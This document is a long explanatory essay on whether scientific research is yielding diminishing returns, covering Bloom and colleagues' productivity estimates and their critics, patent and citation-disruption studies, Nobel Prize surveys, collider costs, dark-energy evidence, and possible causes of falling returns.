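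Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. If a laboratory's budget grows sixfold while graduates' pay triples, its research effort has only doubled. Measuring effort in dollars would make research look less productive every year, because researchers' pay rises as a country gets richer. Counting researchers would leave out equipment and treat all researchers as equally good, whereas this method gives less weight to less talented ones, provided that they earn less.

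From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35% a year. The research effort behind it rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. When they varied how much of each company's research they counted, the estimated fall in the industry's research productivity ranged from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26.

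| Area | Period | Measure of progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | Up 5.3-fold | Down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | Up 7.3-fold | Down 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | Up 2-fold | Down 3.8-fold |
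| Cotton | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Number approved in the US | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | Up 14-fold | Down 4.8-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Productivity growth | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |

The table fits the title of *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, What's New Under the Sun's review of this and related research. Cotton is the exception, but only because the crop figures include research on pesticides and weedkillers. If one counts only seed research, productivity fell nearly fourfold for cotton and 52-fold for corn.

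The medical figures are the least secure. Spending on research into a single disease is hard to measure, so Bloom and colleagues used the number of published clinical trials as a stand-in for effort. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. But the productivity of cancer research had been rising until the mid-1980s. When Bloom and colleagues counted all publications instead of trials, the overall fall in cancer research productivity shrank from 4.8-fold to 1.2-fold. Publications are also an awkward measure of effort, because researchers who split the same work into more papers will look less productive.

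For the whole economy, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. This growth slowed by a factor of less than two between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research effort rose 23-fold without making growth any faster, which accounts for the rest of the 41-fold decline in progress per unit of effort.

The decline averages 5.1% a year. Each year therefore leaves 94.9% of the previous year's research productivity, and after *t* years the fraction left is 0.949ᵗ. Setting this equal to one half gives

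*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(0.949) ≈ 13 years.

The United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. Some of the decline in research productivity may come from crowding, if twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much. Under one assumption about crowding that Bloom and colleagues tried, research productivity halves every 17 years instead of every 13.

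In the model that Bloom and colleagues find most consistent with the data, research productivity falls as technology advances, not simply as time passes. Each 1% improvement in the technology lowers research productivity by β per cent. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while the number of transistors grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, they estimate that β is 3.4. Research productivity therefore halves when the number of transistors on a chip rises 32-fold, but in the economy as a whole it halves after an improvement of about 23%. By this measure, chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any case in the study, even though they are its most famous example of declining productivity. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because companies kept expanding their research, which made chips improve very fast.

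### A technology that gains one unit a year

Suppose a hundred researchers improve a machine by one unit every year. One unit is 10% growth when the machine is at level 10, but only 1% when it reaches level 100. By the economists' definition, research productivity has fallen tenfold, although the team is the same size and no step was harder than the one before.

The definition alone therefore cannot show that discoveries have become harder to make. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 paper, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark. In a long 2021 critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show that a different benchmark can reverse the result. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed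 percentage, the productivity of chip research rose about 64,000-fold, compared with an 18-fold fall under the percentage measure.

Bloom and colleagues had acknowledged that ideas have no natural unit, and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They prefer to measure progress in percentages partly because living standards in countries like the United States have grown by a fairly steady percentage for more than a century, and that can continue only if technology also keeps growing in percentage terms. Many economic models also assume that a constant number of researchers can produce constant percentage growth, and measuring progress this way tests that assumption. In a reply printed with the critique, they add that if a technology improves by only a fixed amount each year while research effort rises sharply, exponential growth must be getting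 harder.

That reply is correct, but it implies that the study measures growth rates rather than how hard it is to have an idea. The 18-fold figure therefore doesn't show whether scientists are running out of discoveries.

Still, counting progress in absolute amounts makes much less difference outside the chip industry. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields have risen by about the same amount every year. Corn research effort rose more than fivefold over the same period, so by the end each effective researcher was adding about a fifth as many bushels per acre. Guzey and colleagues also say that total factor productivity in the United States has grown linearly since 1950. Research effort has multiplied since then, so the absolute gain per researcher must have fallen too. Counting this way reverses the result for chips because chips are the one case in which progress was exponential.

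For medicine, Bloom and colleagues already used an absolute measure, years of life saved, instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade. Guzey and colleagues object to this switch because if one chooses the unit in which progress has been steady, research productivity will seem to fall in any field that hires more researchers. They suggest that each additional year of life may need more ideas than the last, in which case medical researchers became slightly better at producing ideas between 1975 and 2006. Perhaps they did, but the same number of ideas would then add fewer years of life.

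### Mismeasured progress and mismeasured effort

Research on individual technologies may run into diminishing returns even if research as a whole does not, because people keep inventing new technologies. A study of steam engines would have found declining research productivity just as electricity was arriving. Bloom and colleagues therefore use economy-wide figures to rule out this possibility, but those figures are reliable only to the extent that total factor productivity measures innovation.

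Guzey and colleagues think total factor productivity is a terrible measure of progress. In the US, it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, even though the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and American life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its income per person had doubled. The measure also misses most of the value of free services. When readers switched from printed encyclopedias to Wikipedia, measured output fell because they stopped paying.

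These examples show that the measure can be badly wrong over a decade or two, but the error would have to be enormous to explain the whole trend. If research productivity had stayed constant since the 1930s, true growth would now be 41 times the official figure, or 41% a year when measured growth is 1%. Free websites may well be worth more to people than they pay for them, but not enough to raise everyone's living standards by about 40% every year. Mismeasurement probably accounts for some of the decline, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

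Errors in measuring effort could matter more. Bloom and colleagues warn that if they missed some early research, for example by companies that have since disappeared, they would exaggerate the rise in effort. Guzey and colleagues try to get rid of the 18-fold increase for chips in four steps:

- Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces it to 8-fold, which is one of Bloom and colleagues' own estimates.
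- If half of the remaining research concerns other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells, the increase is 4-fold.
- If the most talented people have moved to software and the average researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas, there is no increase at all.
- If older, more bureaucratic companies make researchers half as effective, the effort behind Moore's law has halved.

They present this as an exercise and say it is implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The adjustments for unrelated research correct a measurement. The adjustment for talent may too, although dividing by wages should already capture some of the difference. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies less than talent does. But bureaucracy is a possible reason the same effort produces less progress, so adjusting for it explains part of the decline instead of removing it.

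In *Ideas aren't getting harder to find*, Mastroianni (2022) objects to a broader pessimism about discovery. He and a research assistant had both feared that all the easy ideas were gone, but he insists that people can still discover things. His essay is a useful warning against judging the state of science by how easy past discoveries look, because almost any discovery looks easy once it is in a textbook. The essay doesn't weaken the figures for corn, which come from budgets and harvests.

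### More patents, slower growth

Bloom and colleagues compare research with growth and leave out the step in between, in which researchers have ideas and companies put them to use. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures that step by linking patents, used as a measure of ideas, to census records of American companies from 1977 to 2021.

Real research spending roughly tripled over the period, but patents grew even faster, so companies obtained more patents per dollar. Earlier studies found a decline partly because they looked at companies listed on the stock market, whose share of patents has been shrinking. Fort and colleagues also find that patents per dollar fell among listed companies. However, these companies' patents received more citations from other companies per dollar of research spending. Listed companies also produced more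 breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

They also estimated how a company's patenting changes with its research spending. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in spending went with about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.8% more. Both figures are below 10%, so an individual company faces diminishing returns at any given time. But returns diminished less steeply in the 2010s than in the late 1970s, which is the opposite of what the usual story implies.

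The link from patents to growth had not weakened either. If a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the study period and 3.7 points faster at the end. Instead, the part of growth that patents do not predict fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues cannot say exactly why, but they suggest that companies may be benefiting less from each other's ideas, or that large companies may be keeping competitors out. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas might just be harder to sell.

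This is the most serious challenge to Bloom and colleagues' interpretation, but it depends on what patents measure. Companies keep many inventions secret, and a patent office can start granting patents more or less readily. Fort and colleagues answer that if patents had become worthless, their link to growth should have weakened. They accept that the ideas companies don't patent may be more important for growth and may have become harder to find. The results are also correlations. A company with a promising product may spend more on research and file more patents without the extra spending causing the extra patents.

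The two studies also measure research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues ask how many new patents a dollar buys, whereas Bloom and colleagues would ask by what percentage it increases the stock of ideas. If a company with a hundred patents adds ten every year for the same spending, its productivity is steady by the first measure but falls by the second, because ten is a shrinking share of the total. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for companies do not guarantee faster growth in the stock of patents, but they find that this stock has been growing faster for the country as a whole.

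Which interpretation is right affects how much AI researchers could speed up growth. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if the main problem is that each researcher adds less, the remedy is more researchers, which AI could supply. If the problem lies elsewhere, adding researchers may help less than hoped. The group employs one of the economists behind the patent study, so it is not neutral. That study found that patents are still associated with growth, so more ideas should still help, even if they can't make up for everything else that has gone wrong.

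### How the disruption index works

Patents are a poor measure of basic science, since nobody can patent a law of nature. The most widely discussed evidence on science itself is *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, *Nature*, 2023), which uses a citation-based score called the disruption index. If a paper changes its field, later researchers should cite it and stop citing the work it built on, but if it only adds to that work, they should cite both.

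The score of a paper X depends on every later paper that cites X or anything in X's reference list. Suppose X lists a single earlier work, R, and five later papers cite X, R or both.

| Later paper | Cites X | Cites R | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | +1 |
| B | Yes | No | +1 |
| C | Yes | No | +1 |
| D | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| E | No | Yes | 0 |

The index is the average contribution, here (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. It ranges from −1, when every paper that cites X also cites its sources, to 1, when no later paper cites the sources. Paper E adds nothing to the numerator but counts in the denominator, so it pulls the index towards zero.

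Park and colleagues calculated this for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The average for patents also fell steeply between 1980 and 2010. They also found that words about making things became less common and words about improving them became more common. That evidence does not depend on citations, but scientific writing changes for many reasons.

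### Missing references and longer lists

The index gives a badly wrong score when a database has lost a paper's references. If the database has no reference list for X, nothing connects X to R, so paper D appears to cite only X and counts as +1. Paper E is no longer connected to X, so it drops out of the calculation. The score becomes 4/4 = 1, the maximum.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) presents evidence that this happened on a large scale. Most of the papers and patents with a score of exactly 1 had no references in the database, and their share fell over time. The original study's charts left them out by mistake, but its averages included them. The critics found that these works drove the decline in all six data sources they examined. Many of the original documents did contain references, but the databases had not recorded them.

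Suppose papers with complete records score 0.02 on average in every decade, papers with missing references score 1, and the share with missing references falls from 40% to 5%. The overall average would then fall from 0.41 to 0.07 only because databases have better records of recent papers, even though papers have not become less disruptive.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 with *Robust evidence for declining disruptiveness*, which removed the works without references, used the critics' preferred data and still found a statistically significant decline. They also said that the critics' data contained nearly three times as many papers without references as their own, partly because it included types of document known for poor records. This is a good defence against the charge that there was no decline at all. But with tens of millions of papers, even a tiny change is statistically significant,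 so the reply does not show that the decline was as steep as in the original charts.

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) raises a separate problem. Scientists publish more papers than they used to, and each paper lists more references. In the example, if five more papers cite R but not X, X's score drops from 0.4 to 0.2. If paper A has a longer reference list and also cites R for thoroughness, it changes from +1 to −1, and the original score of 0.4 drops to zero. Neither change means that X had less influence on its field.

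Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In the original study, they adjusted the index for changes in citation habits and compared the real citations with randomly shuffled versions. The decline remained after both checks. But the shuffling kept the number of references in each paper the same, so a paper with no recorded references still had none and still scored 1. The critics found that, because of these papers, random citations alone could reproduce the decline.

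As of 2026, the two sides have not agreed on a corrected figure. The average probably fell somewhat, but much less than the original charts showed, and it is unclear how much of this smaller decline comes from longer reference lists.

Even a perfect disruption index would not measure all of scientific progress. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which gave physicists and chemists a practical way to calculate how electrons behave in materials, scores −0.22, because people who use the method tend to cite the earlier theory as well. Kohn later shared a Nobel Prize for this line of work. The average score can also fall just because scientists publish more ordinary papers. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant. If that count is right, science still produces about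 as many of these papers as it did decades ago, but with far more scientists.

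## Are returns diminishing in physics in particular?

Returns are almost certainly diminishing in fundamental physics. Colliders need far more money and people than they did fifty years ago, and their results keep confirming a theory that physicists already had by the end of the 1970s. Returns are better in physics as a whole, because fields such as gravitational-wave astronomy and quantum information are young and still produce results quickly. Nobody has a figure for physics like the ones economists have for corn, because discoveries have no standard unit. Comparisons of Nobel Prizes, which people often quote instead, are weaker evidence than the record of the colliders.

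### Physicists' rankings of Nobel discoveries

In 2018 Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, asked 93 physicists from leading universities to compare pairs of discoveries that had won the Nobel Prize and say which in each pair was more important. Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018) reproduces part of their essay in The Atlantic. One pair might be the Compton effect, which showed that light can bounce off electrons as if it consisted of particles, and giant magnetoresistance, which made much denser hard disks possible. The physicists judged 1,370 pairs, and Collison and Nielsen worked out how often discoveries from each decade beat those from other decades.

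According to Clancy's *Science is getting harder*, physics discoveries from the 1910s, 1920s and 1930s did best, and the field has broadly declined since. Chemistry and medicine show no such decline. In both, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century did better than those from the first.

If the pairs covered nine decades evenly, each decade was in about 300 comparisons, and chance would move its score by only about three percentage points. The meaning of "important" is a bigger problem. Almost everything physicists have done since the 1920s uses quantum mechanics, so they will naturally rank it above later work that depends on it, however hard that work was. This is a form of fishing out, because nobody can discover quantum mechanics again, but it is little evidence of how productive physicists are on the remaining problems.

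The survey also covers only prizewinners, and the committee honours about one discovery a year no matter how many physicists there are. Clancy thinks even a flat trend in the rankings would be worrying, because the best discovery from a large field should be better than the best from a small one. But if physicists now make ten excellent discoveries a year instead of two, a survey of prizewinners will miss most of the increase.

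The ranking stops at the end of the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), say this is because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes, too few for a good estimate. That count seems too low. By 2018 the physics committee had honoured at least five: an extremely cold gas whose atoms share one quantum state (1995), neutrino mass (1998), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015). It has since honoured others, including the discovery of a planet orbiting a Sun-like star (1995). A new survey could therefore include the 1990s, and that decade might rank quite high.

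### The growing wait for a prize

Physicists also wait longer for their prizes. In a 2014 letter to *Nature*, Santo Fortunato and colleagues reported that only 11% of physics prizes before 1940 came more than twenty years after the discovery, compared with 60% since 1985. Clancy finds a similar change in physics, chemistry and medicine combined. Until the 1970s, about 90% of the prizewinning papers were less than twenty years old, but by 2015 only about half were.

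The science journalist John Horgan (2014) sees the delay, along with physicists' fascination with highly speculative ideas, as a sign that physics is running out of fundamental discoveries. But Knight Science Journalism, an MIT programme that reviews science reporting, suggested other reasons for the delay. There are many more scientists than there used to be, and they work in larger groups, so it is harder to pick out the three people who may share a prize.

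A queue could also produce the delay. Suppose physicists make two prizeworthy discoveries every year and the committee honours one, always taking the oldest. The wait then grows by six months every year, even though the rate of discovery stays the same. Clancy doubts that a queue fully explains the delay, because the committee can honour a discovery out of turn when it is important enough. It did so for gravitational waves, awarding the prize two years after LIGO first detected them.

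The delay before the Higgs boson prize had a different cause. Peter Higgs and François Englert published the idea in 1964 and won the prize in 2013, which counts as a delay of 49 years in the statistics. For most of that time nobody had a machine powerful enough to test the idea, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the particle only in 2012. The delay therefore partly measures how long physicists need to check an idea, and a longer check is a kind of diminishing return even if good ideas are as common as ever.

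### Fifty years of the Standard Model

The evidence from colliders depends less on judgments about which discoveries matter. Physicists completed the Standard Model in the 1970s, and later experiments found particles it predicted, including the W and Z bosons in 1983, the top quark in 1995 and the Higgs boson in 2012. Collider experiments have found no confirmed departure from its predictions. The one accepted correction, that neutrinos have mass, came from underground detectors that recorded neutrinos from the atmosphere and the Sun.

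The Standard Model of particle physics is incomplete. In *Europe's Future Circular Collider could revolutionize particle physics*, Canelli (2026) points out that the model cannot account for dark matter or explain why the universe contains so little antimatter. Physicists therefore know there is more to discover, but they don't know whether any collider they could build would reveal it.

The most promising current anomaly is in the decay of B mesons, short-lived particles that contain a bottom antiquark. About one in a million decays into a kaon, a pion and two muons. In the Standard Model, this decay happens only through an indirect process in which heavy particles appear briefly. An undiscovered heavy particle could also take part and change the angles at which the products fly off, even if the collider lacks the energy to create that particle directly.

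LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), picked out about 12,000 of these decays from some 650 billion B mesons. Physics Today's *Analysis of B-meson decay hints at new physics* (2026) reports that the angles differ from the prediction by about four standard deviations (4σ). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 16,000 tries. By convention, physicists claim a discovery only at 5σ, or about once in 1.7 million tries by the same calculation.

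The main worry is that the prediction may be wrong. Chance is less of a concern, because LHCb first saw the discrepancy in 2013 and CMS, a separate experiment, has seen a weaker version of it. Charm quarks can also appear in the roundabout process, and their effect is hard to calculate. *Recent results in b→sℓℓ transitions at LHCb* (Juan Castella, 2026) shows how much such details matter. When one analysis of the same decay estimated the charm effects from the data and let more quantities vary, the main discrepancy was only 2.1σ. In a related decay, the disagreement is 4σ with one team's theoretical inputs and 1.6σ with another's.

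LHCb has since recorded about three times as much data as it had before. The first results include *Evidence for the decay B⁰→μ⁺μ⁻ and improved measurements of the decay B⁰ₛ→μ⁺μ⁻* (2026), on even rarer decays, and these all agree with the Standard Model. More data should soon give a more precise measurement of the anomaly, but that will not resolve it if the prediction is wrong.

A famous anomaly in physics disappeared after theorists revised their prediction. For two decades, the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, seemed to be slightly more magnetic than the Standard Model predicts. In 2025, physicists at Fermilab published their experiment's final measurement, which was accurate to 127 parts per billion and agreed with the revised prediction.

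### The price of a bigger collider

The 1974 paper in which Samuel Ting's team announced a particle made from charm quarks had fourteen authors. Each of the two 2012 papers announcing the Higgs boson had about 3,000. Finding the Higgs boson did take far more than fourteen people, but the comparison exaggerates the change, because the later papers list everyone who helped build and run the detector, and the same people produce hundreds of other papers.

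Costs have risen as well. The table gives collision energies in TeV, or trillions of electronvolts.

| Collider | Ring | Collisions | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting Super Collider | 83 km | Protons, about 40 TeV | About $11 billion by the last estimates | US Congress cancelled it in 1993 |
| LHC | 27 km | Protons, 13.6 TeV | About 4.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator | Due to run until 2041 |
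| Future Circular Collider, first stage (FCC-ee) | 91 km | Electrons and positrons, 0.24 TeV for studying the Higgs boson | About €16 billion | Decision due by 2028 |

The LHC was relatively cheap because it reused the tunnel built for an earlier collider, LEP. Even so, Canelli writes that CERN had to cut about 800 permanent staff to pay for it, and the United States contributed around half a billion dollars.

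On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council adopted a strategy that names FCC-ee as the preferred successor to the LHC, but it has not yet approved the machine. CERN still has to find a workable way to pay for it, and the Council intends to decide by 2028 (CERN, 2026). Germany, the largest contributor, has expressed doubts about the cost, and operation might begin in the late 2040s, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), a German news report. Existing experiments also face funding problems. Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026) reports that Giorgio Parisi and David Politzer have joined a protest against Britain's decision to stop supporting an upgrade of LHCb.

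FCC-ee would collide particles at much lower energy than the LHC does, but electron collisions are cleaner than proton collisions, and it would make enormous numbers of well-understood particles. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) gives an expected yield of 6 trillion Z bosons over fifteen years. The experiments at LEP recorded about 17 million. With 350,000 times as many, random errors would shrink by a factor of about 600, although other sources of error would not shrink as much. Each Z boson would cost far less than in the past, but the machine might not find any new laws of nature.

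A proton collider could later use the same tunnel. Canelli says it would reach more than twice the energy planned for the cancelled American machine, or about six times the energy of the LHC.

### Why quantum gravity resists experiment

Even six times the energy would make almost no difference to quantum gravity. Theorists expect quantum effects to become as strong as ordinary gravity near the Planck energy, which they get by combining the constants of quantum theory (*ħ*), relativity (*c*) and gravity (*G*):

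*E* = √(*ħc*⁵/*G*) ≈ 1.22 × 10¹⁶ TeV.

Dividing this by the LHC's collision energy gives

(1.22 × 10¹⁶ TeV) / (13.6 TeV) ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴.

The Planck energy is 900 trillion times the LHC's collision energy. With magnets of the same strength, a proton collider's energy grows in proportion to its circumference, so a ring that reached the Planck energy would be about 2,600 light-years around.

The effects that physicists could look for at lower energies are smaller still. In the usual estimates, they shrink with the square of the energy ratio, to about one part in 10³⁰ at the LHC. Faster calculation does not close this gap.

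Astronomers can sometimes get round the problem by looking for tiny effects that build up over long distances. In 2009 a space telescope recorded gamma rays that had travelled for about seven billion years. If space were grainy at the Planck scale and this slowed high-energy light in the simplest way, the most energetic ray would have arrived noticeably later than the others, but it arrived within about a second of them. That rules out one kind of effect, but many approaches to quantum gravity never predicted it.

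### Dark energy

A new law may be more likely to come from telescopes than from colliders. In 1997 the cosmologist Joshua Frieman and a colleague planned a workshop on whether the universe contained an unknown form of energy, and only a few dozen people signed up. After two teams announced in early 1998 that distant exploding stars seemed to be speeding away from us, everyone wanted to come, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Physicists now call the cause dark energy and think it makes up about 70% of the universe.

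The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never changes. Cosmologists test it with a number *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. To allow for change they write

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, estimate that *w*₀ is −0.86 and *w*ₐ is −0.60. On these figures *w* is −0.86 today but was −1.16 when the universe was half its present size. Below −1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands, and the simplest theories of changing dark energy do not permit that. If the result is right, physicists have more to explain than a gradual fading.

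The evidence for changing dark energy comes from combining three kinds of measurement: the pattern of galaxies across the sky, the brightness of exploding stars, and the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which had mapped 14 million galaxies, reported a 4.2σ preference for changing dark energy when it used one set of exploding stars. Another team then recalibrated the data on those stars, and the preference fell to 3.2σ. Camilleri and colleagues combined two large collections, 2,884 exploding stars in all, and got 3.3σ.

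Other recent analyses give weaker support. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses data from the South Pole Telescope, finds that two of three collections of exploding stars now give less than 3σ. Mukherjee and More (2026) got 2.4σ in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* when they left out the microwave background. These results are not independent, because most of them rely on the same DESI galaxies.

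Cosmologists disagree about how convincing the evidence is that dark energy is fading. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as saying she was "very convinced". Lahav and Shah (2026) are more cautious in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*. They translate 3.2σ into odds of about five to one, and point out that other discrepancies of two or three σ have vanished after better analysis. But they also note that a cosmological constant implies that the three kinds of neutrino have a combined mass below 0.048 electronvolts, whereas laboratory experiments require at least 0.058.

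Five to one seems a reasonable summary for now. If DESI's result holds, cosmologists will have made two fundamental discoveries about dark energy in about thirty years. DESI cost less than $100 million to build, partly because it uses an existing telescope, so the second discovery would have been cheap.

### Counting laws, surprises, measurements or uses

Measured by new laws per physicist, returns have fallen steeply. Historians have counted roughly a thousand academic physicists worldwide around 1900, and within thirty years physicists had developed relativity and quantum mechanics. More than ten thousand scientists now use CERN alone. Since the 1970s, physicists have made two major additions to the accepted laws, neutrino mass and dark energy. Two additions are too few to prove that physicists discover new laws less often than before, but the fall per physicist is far too large to be explained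 by the method of counting.

Surprises are more common, especially outside fundamental physics. In 1995 astronomers found a giant planet that circles its star in about four days, much closer in than theories of planet formation had suggested. In 2007 physicists in Würzburg confirmed that a certain material conducts electricity along its edges while its interior insulates. The material is an example of topological matter, whose behaviour depends on overall mathematical properties that small defects cannot change. Neither discovery needed a new law of physics. Counting only fundamental physics would leave out both, along with the work of most physicists.

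Measurements have multiplied fastest. By late 2025, astronomers had confirmed about 6,000 planets around other stars, and LIGO and its partner observatories had recorded about 300 likely gravitational-wave signals. A clear signal from January 2025 let physicists test Stephen Hawking's 1971 prediction that the total surface area of black holes never shrinks. Consistent with the prediction, two black holes with a combined area of about 240,000 square kilometres had merged into one of about 400,000. Extending a detector's range increases the number of signals more than proportionally, so returns are rising by this measure. But later mergers are usually less informative than the first, so someone who counts surprising results instead could conclude that returns are declining.

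The answer changes again if physics is judged by its practical uses. Quantum information, the study of how to compute and communicate with quantum systems, has produced both new theory and an industry. In 2024 Google showed that making a quantum memory larger can lower its error rate, which any useful quantum computer will require. The Higgs boson has no practical use so far. In The New World, the science writer Philip Ball counts it and dark energy among the transformative discoveries that did nothing for economic growth, so economic figures would not reflect them at all.

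All of these counts are least reliable for recent work. General relativity dates from 1915, but a survey in 1950 would have found almost no uses for it. Engineers first needed it in the 1970s, for satellite navigation.

### Horgan, Hossenfelder and the case for another collider

Horgan argues, as he first did at length in his 1996 book *The End of Science*, that physics has become a victim of its own success, because its main theories are true and later physicists can only extend them. In Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?* he complains that many physicists remain committed to strings, which he considers too small ever to observe, and multiverses, which he considers too large. He accepts one exception to the slowdown, the acceleration of the universe. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* calls it by far the most thrilling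 revelation of recent decades, though so far only "an odd twist of big bang cosmology".

The usual reply is that people have said this before. In 1894, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics, Albert Michelson declared that physicists had already discovered the more important laws. His mistake shows how badly a leading physicist can misjudge the future, but not that another revolution is coming. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko gave Horgan a better answer. He agreed that easy discoveries are getting rarer, but thought further discoveries would require more resources and larger projects, not that they would stop. The evidence from physics fits Odlyzko's view better than Horgan's. The Higgs boson was difficult and expensive to find, but physicists found it. Quantum gravity is the best case for Horgan, because no foreseeable budget could pay for a direct test.

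Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist, puts more of the blame on physicists. Her 2018 book *Lost in Math* criticises an argument called naturalness. In the Standard Model, quantum effects should push the Higgs boson's mass up towards the highest energy at which the theory works. If that is the Planck energy, different contributions have to cancel to about one part in 10³⁴ to leave the observed mass. Many theorists found this implausible and expected the LHC to find new particles that would make the cancellation automatic, but it has found none.

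Hossenfelder objects that nobody knows how likely different values of nature's constants are, so nobody can call the observed values improbable. She would rather theorists worked on real contradictions between theories, or between theory and data, and funders supported other experiments before a larger collider. The LHC's results have strengthened her criticism. But the failure of one argument for new particles isn't evidence against them, and the Standard Model doesn't account for dark matter, which is a real contradiction with the data.

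Defenders of particle physics argue that progress has been slow partly because governments did not build the machines. Canelli thinks the cancelled American collider would probably have found the Higgs boson years earlier, and that its higher energy might have revealed more. Defenders also want to study the Higgs boson because it is central to the Standard Model and physicists have measured many of its properties only roughly. CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, adds that participating countries would benefit from new technology such as better superconductors. That is a weak argument for a collider, since governments could fund superconductor research directly.

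Physicists also knew that the LHC would find something new, because without a Higgs boson or something similar, the Standard Model gives probabilities above 100% for some collisions at around 1 TeV. No comparable argument applies to its successor, FCC-ee. It would certainly produce better measurements, but finding a new law would depend on luck.

Whether that is worth €16 billion depends on what else the money could buy. It would pay for more than 150 instruments at DESI's price, but physicists do not have 150 proposals as good as DESI, and many of the best would need telescopes that do not yet exist. Returns would therefore diminish there too, even if DESI really has found changing dark energy. The fair comparison is between the collider and the projects that would go unfunded if it were built.

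## Why would returns fall, and which of the causes could AI remove?

Falling returns have at least five possible explanations, and several could be true at once. The easiest discoveries may already have been made, or researchers may need longer to learn what others already know. New evidence may cost more to collect, large fields may overlook good ideas, and scientific institutions may have got worse. AI can probably help most by shortening the time it takes to learn a field. It can do much less about the cost of evidence, which is the biggest obstacle in fundamental physics.

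### The easiest discoveries come first

Researchers tend to solve easy problems before hard ones, so the problems that remain get harder. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave the classic version of this argument in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. According to Cotton-Barratt, who wrote about research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher started from the observation that resources for science had grown exponentially while first-rate discoveries had kept arriving at a steady rate. That is what happens if the total number of discoveries, *F*, grows with the logarithm of the resources, *R*:

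*F* = *k* log₂ *R* + constant.

Every doubling of resources then brings *k* more discoveries, however large the field already is.

Cotton-Barratt reached the same law by assuming instead that a field contains many unrelated problems that vary enormously in difficulty. For example, a field might have ten problems that take one year of work each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred. Researchers who start with the easiest need 10 years of work for the first ten problems, 100 for the next ten and 1,000 for the last ten. Cotton-Barratt expects better returns than this when a field is new and worse ones when it is nearly exhausted.

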